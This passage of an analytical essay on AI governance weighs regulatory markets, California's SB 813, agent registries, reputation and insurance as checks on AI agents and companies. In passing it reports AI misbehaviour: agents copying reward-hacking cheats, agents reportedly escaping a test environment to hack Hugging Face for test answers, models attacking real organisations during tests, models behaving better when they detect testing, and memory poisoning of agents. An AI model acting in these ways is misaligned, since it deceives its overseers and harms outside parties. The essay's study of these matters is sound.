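With δ at 0.9 and a one in ten chance of detection each year, leniency pays only if it raises income by more than 90 per cent. If the chance is one in fifty, a gain of more than 18 per cent is enough. If a regulator has three equally large customers and one threatens to leave, giving in means keeping three fees instead of two, a gain of 50 per cent. The risk of losing its licence would therefore restrain the regulator when the chance of detection is one in ten, but not when it is one in fifty. This is a realistic worry for the most advanced AI models, which few companies build. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators.

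Concern for its reputation may not keep a regulator strict either. Clark and Hadfield cite Baghai and Becker's (2019) study of the rating agency S&P, which had to withdraw some ratings because of errors. S&P recovered from the damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Unlike Greif's merchants, who want honest agents, an issuer paying for a rating may not mind a generous agency.

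Clark and Hadfield blame the rating agencies' failure on a lack of oversight. The SEC shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over their ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Two firms dominated the market, and so many financial rules relied on their ratings that the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw its approval. This explanation is convincing, but it also shows that a regulatory market requires a lot of a government, which must be able to do without any one of its regulators.

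The same paper looks at the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety checking. In 2015, government investigators had found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did such work at manufacturers but had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Independent regulators would have removed Boeing's conflict of interest but would not have made the FAA more attentive.

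Clark and Hadfield find two other cases more hopeful. In one, five countries accept a single private audit of a medical device maker, and officials check the auditors. The number of companies taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which suggests that companies like the scheme but not that it makes devices safer. In the other, a public board has overseen the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales since a 2007 reform. Nine bodies were approved when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but they have changed their methods little, and most are tied to a professional title, which makes it hard for an individual lawyer to switch. Clark and Hadfield's proposal depends on the threat that a government will take away a private regulator's licence for poor results, but they don't report this happening in any of the four cases.

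How regulators earn their money also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulatory markets as an evolutionary game, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs. It compares two ways for a government to reward private regulators. A "bounty" incentive rewards a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive rewards a regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

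The bounty tends to undermine itself because good tests lead companies to behave safely, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch and no return on their investment in the tests. The vigilant incentive still rewards regulators when nothing goes wrong, much as the judge in the 1990 paper earns fees for answering queries even when nobody cheats. But it depends on the government being able to discover what a regulator missed, so it can't make up for weak audits.

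### Voluntary versions

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that rewards AI developers for joining. Private bodies, which the government authorises and oversees, would certify participating developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This might be easier to pass than a law requiring developers to buy regulatory services. But a developer that expected to fail could stay out, and people harmed by a certified model would have a weaker claim against its maker.

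An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have worked in a similar way. According to a California State Senate analysis, private organisations would have certified that developers exercised "heightened care" to prevent injury and damage. Certified developers would have received legal protection, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-amended bill on 9 September 2026 that sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI systems. A California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* requires each IVO to report annually to a state agency and the legislature. A companion law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors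 by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. A software trade association opposed both bills, fearing a patchwork of rules, while OpenAI supported them.

California will thus have a say in who assesses AI systems, but SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO. In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, a company must choose a regulator even if it dislikes strict ones. Under SB 813, a company will seek an assessment only if it expects customers, investors or insurers to value the result, so the scheme relies more on reputation than a regulatory market would. Hadfield and Clark foresaw a voluntary start, in which an industry consortium would approve regulators until a public agency took over, but they wanted the consortium to plan for that handover from the beginning.

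Some of the people behind these ideas have interests in them. Hadfield advises Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which a regulatory market would regulate, and he and Hadfield both had ties to OpenAI when they first published the proposal. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but AI companies might well prefer a regulator they can choose, which is a good reason to examine closely how the government would catch a lenient one.

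Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access without any law requiring it. In October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners report to a government agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

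## Could reputation keep AI agents and their makers honest?

A critical report from METR hurts an AI company only if somebody acts on it. In the two medieval models, people act on bad news under five conditions. A trader must keep the same identity between rounds. His future trade must be worth more to him than anything he can gain by cheating. Somebody must be able to detect the cheating and judge who was at fault. Other traders must refuse to deal with him because refusing is in their interest. And the person he harms must be his trading partner, who has a reason to complain. AI agents have the most trouble meeting the identity condition. AI companies have lasting identities, but the people they harm may not be their customers.

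### What must a new name cost?

An operator can shut down a disgraced AI agent and start an identical one under another name within seconds. Milgrom and colleagues did not allow for this, but the following calculation, which is not theirs, adds it to their model. Suppose a trader who refuses to pay a judgment can come back next round under a clean name, at a cost of k. That cost is worth δk today, so he will never pay a judgment that costs him more than δk.

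In the Champagne example, where one honest trade earns 1 before the query fee, a judgment must cost the cheater at least 6. With δ at 0.9, k, the cost of a new name, must then be at least 6.67. The 6.67 equals everything he could ever earn with the name, valued at the time he buys it.

The result is so extreme because future trade in that example is worth only just enough to keep a trader honest. If δ is 0.99, a lifetime of trade under the new name is worth about 67, but the name still needs to cost only about 6. So in a valuable market, the price of a name can be modest compared with what it brings in. But it can't be zero, because a cheater who can get a new name for free keeps his future trade whatever he does, and no judge can make him pay.

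Charging everyone for a name would also hurt honest newcomers. In the Champagne example, a newcomer who paid 6.67 to enter would earn nothing over his whole career. Charging only the cheaters would be better, but then somebody has to know who is behind each new name.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield wants the law to give AI agents a public, durable and traceable identity, much as it does for companies. A register could name the person or business that answers for each agent. If legislatures one day let agents own property and sue and be sued, the register would instead record the agent's own assets and obligations. Anyone doing business with an agent would be legally required to check its registration. If the agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration and the agent would lose its market, which Hadfield calls a form of "off-switch".

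A law requiring buyers to check that an AI agent is registered would resemble the rule in the 1990 law merchant model that a merchant must query the judge before he trades. The merchant checked to keep his right of appeal, while a buyer would check because the law required it. The law would therefore cover buyers who have no reason of their own to check because the agent's misconduct hurts somebody else. But the state would have to catch buyers who didn't check, which the judge never had to do. Courts could perhaps get some of the wider coverage with less policing by refusing to hear claims from anyone who knowingly dealt with an unregistered agent.

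Hadfield thinks private registries are not enough because they can manage relations only between the parties to a deal and among their own members, and someone an agent injures may be neither a party nor a member. Several private registries would also divide the market, and an agent expelled from one could presumably join another, as Bloumeroot moved to Bruges.

Registration keeps operators from escaping a bad record under a new name only if the record follows the person behind it. An operator who can set up a new shell company for a small fee can still escape. It may also be hard to decide what the operator should answer for. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions.

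### Is it still the same agent?

Even a registered name may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that an agent built on a language model is a bundle of replaceable parts: the model, its instructions, its memory and the tools it may use. The operator can change any of these and keep the name. A customer who hires an agent because of its thousand good deals may therefore get a different model with different instructions. Under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a reputation is attached to a digital wallet, and the operator can replace every part of the agent without losing the reputation.

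Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment can't work on such an agent, because its model does not change while it is in use. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone adds a note to an agent's context saying it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may well express remorse, but it loses the lesson when the context resets. A separate memory does not solve this, since operators can edit it and attackers can corrupt it. In one study they cite, attackers planted false memories with a 98.2 per cent success rate.

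This argument about punishment requires more than the medieval models do. The judge's system only requires that cheating lose money for the person who decides how to trade, not that the cheater feel ashamed or reform. For an AI agent, that person is usually the operator. Reputation can also work by selection, because customers who leave bad agents for good ones are better off even if the bad agents learn nothing.

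Hu and colleagues accept that operators can bear the consequences today. They expect this to become harder as agents hand work to other agents, and impossible where an agent has no owner. But they say reputation works on corporations because the people behind them can lose money or their jobs. The same should be true of any agent whose owner is known.

They also cite proofs that fake identities can defeat reputation systems. The proofs assume either that no central authority limits the number of identities or that the system treats all identities alike. A public register could limit identities and distinguish between them, so the proofs are an argument for having one.

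The problem of replaceable parts is more serious. Customers can't select good agents if they can learn little about the next deal from a good record. Hu and colleagues would use cryptography to tie an agent's name to its parts, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They would also have software monitor agents as they act and stop those that break their declared rules. They present both measures as a replacement for reputation, but the first looks more like a repair, because customers would again have a record that refers to the agent they are hiring. Somebody would still have to decide how large a change must be to trigger a new evaluation.

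### When a good reputation is a temptation

If an agent does keep its name and parts, a better reputation should make it more honest, since it has more business to lose. But customers also trust a reputable agent with more money, which gives it more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) work out which effect is stronger.

In their model, an agent attracts more business as its ratings improve and its record grows longer. In each round it either serves its customers and collects a fee, or steals part of the money it holds and starts again with almost no reputation. With the paper's main values, an agent that handles 100 can steal 70 or earn a fee of 6. If reputations change very slowly, an honest agent can expect that fee in every round. At a δ of 0.9, those fees are worth 60 in total, which is less than the 70 it could steal, so each increase in business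 adds more to what the agent can steal than to what it can earn honestly. At a δ of 0.95, the fees are worth 120, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

The agent may wait before stealing, because starting again is costly. If the most business any agent can attract is 100, a restart in the paper's main case costs 5 and a new identity attracts business of only 1. With δ at 0.9, the formula implies that the agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45, and steals above that. Until the theft, customers would see a spotless record. Hu and colleagues describe a faster version, in which an agent builds its record through many tiny deals within hours and then exploits it in a single large one.

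A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can remove the temptation. Suppose the agent must put down 20 for every 100 it handles, and tying up that money costs it 3 per cent a round. Stealing now brings in 50, while its honest income is worth 54. But the deposit also makes honest business less profitable, so in the model the agent spends less on the quality of its work.

Gatta and colleagues also find that an agent has less reason to cheat if it must then restart under a new name than if it can carry on under a tarnished one. This is compatible with the calculation about clean names, which assumed that a new name was as good as an old one. Here customers give newcomers hardly any business, so a cheater that restarts loses nearly everything it had built up. Distrust of newcomers has the same effect as k, and it again burdens honest newcomers too.

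Customers in the model are probably more trusting than real ones would be. They respond to an agent's record but don't consider whether the agent would now gain by robbing them. Customers who did consider this could limit how much they hand over, and the agent's temptation to rob them would stop growing.

### Records that agents can change

The judge in the 1990 model keeps a record that traders can't alter, while AI agents might be able to erase or falsify theirs. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei (2025) in which players can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among "medium-lived" ones. The medieval models' lesson that a long future keeps people honest therefore holds only if the record is secure.

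A permanent record is not always best either. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite research in which erasing records makes customers better off, or stops them from crowding towards a few agents with long, favourable histories.

Publicity may even spread bad conduct among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see how their teammates had done a task. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed review. Having work rejected is a much milder punishment than losing all future trade, so this doesn't show that boycotts would fail. But it suggests that a public record should show the penalty at least as clearly as the cheat.

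### Can anyone judge an AI company?

An AI company can't discard its name so easily, because its staff, investors and contracts tie it to its past. It also expects to be in business for years, so it has a lot to lose. But its conduct is harder to judge, because most knowledge about its models stays inside the company.

Outside tests can fill part of this gap. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests the safety of AI models and publishes every result. Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато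 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. Customers can use these results to compare models, but the wide difference between Google's two models means that a company's name alone is a poor guide to how its models behave.

Unlike a case before the judge in the 1990 model, a test has no victim and no compensation to pay. It measures how often an AI model cheats under set conditions, which may differ from those in a customer's office. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. But tests don't depend on victims coming forward, and every model faces the same ones.

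Complaints from users have the opposite weakness. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and classifies 121 of them as severe. These incidents, if they happened, affected real users. But the site describes them as "Reports, not verified events", and an AI model classifies them. Nobody has heard the other side, so a company could fairly object to losing business over them. Neither collection settles who wronged whom, which was the judge's main job.

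Customers may also find it hard to leave. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which most AI agents relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A business that refused to deal with one of the three developers would have few alternatives, and might put up with a lot, as Nahray's correspondents did.

### Harm to people who are not customers

A larger difficulty is that customers may have no reason to leave. Merchants in both medieval models avoid a cheater because he would probably cheat them too. But an AI company can serve its customers well while its models endanger people who aren't its customers and so can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Muncaster (2026)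 reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Even if every customer left, the company could lose no more than its future business is worth. Suppose (with invented figures) that a company is worth $100 billion, and that skipping a safety test would save it $2 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the company and costs outsiders $1,000 billion. The company's expected loss is $1 billion, so it gains by skipping the test, even though the expected harm to outsiders is $10 billion.

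Legal liability can supply some of the missing penalty by letting outsiders claim compensation, as a cheated merchant could through the judge. This matters a great deal if customers would have stayed, because the company would otherwise lose almost nothing. But a court can't take more than the company has, so liability doesn't change the decision in the example.

Compulsory insurance could change the company's decision. An insurer that covered the whole loss and knew whether the company had run the test would charge about $10 billion more if it hadn't, so the company would run it. But the insurer would need to be able to pay $1,000 billion, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody yet has the actuarial methods to price the risks of AI agents. Insurance is more promising for moderate harms, such as an agent that ruins a supplier. Hadfield says that agents with legal personhood would need assets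 or insurance to pay such claims.

A government would have to act before the worst harms happen. It could license models and refuse a licence to a developer that had skipped the test. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a lighter measure, a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would only have to disclose what they had built, how they had tested it and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could stop a dangerous one by suspending its registration. Customers would then have to refuse to deal even when the danger was to somebody else. But they would be enforcing the government's judgment rather than their own, and the government would have to recognise the danger in time.
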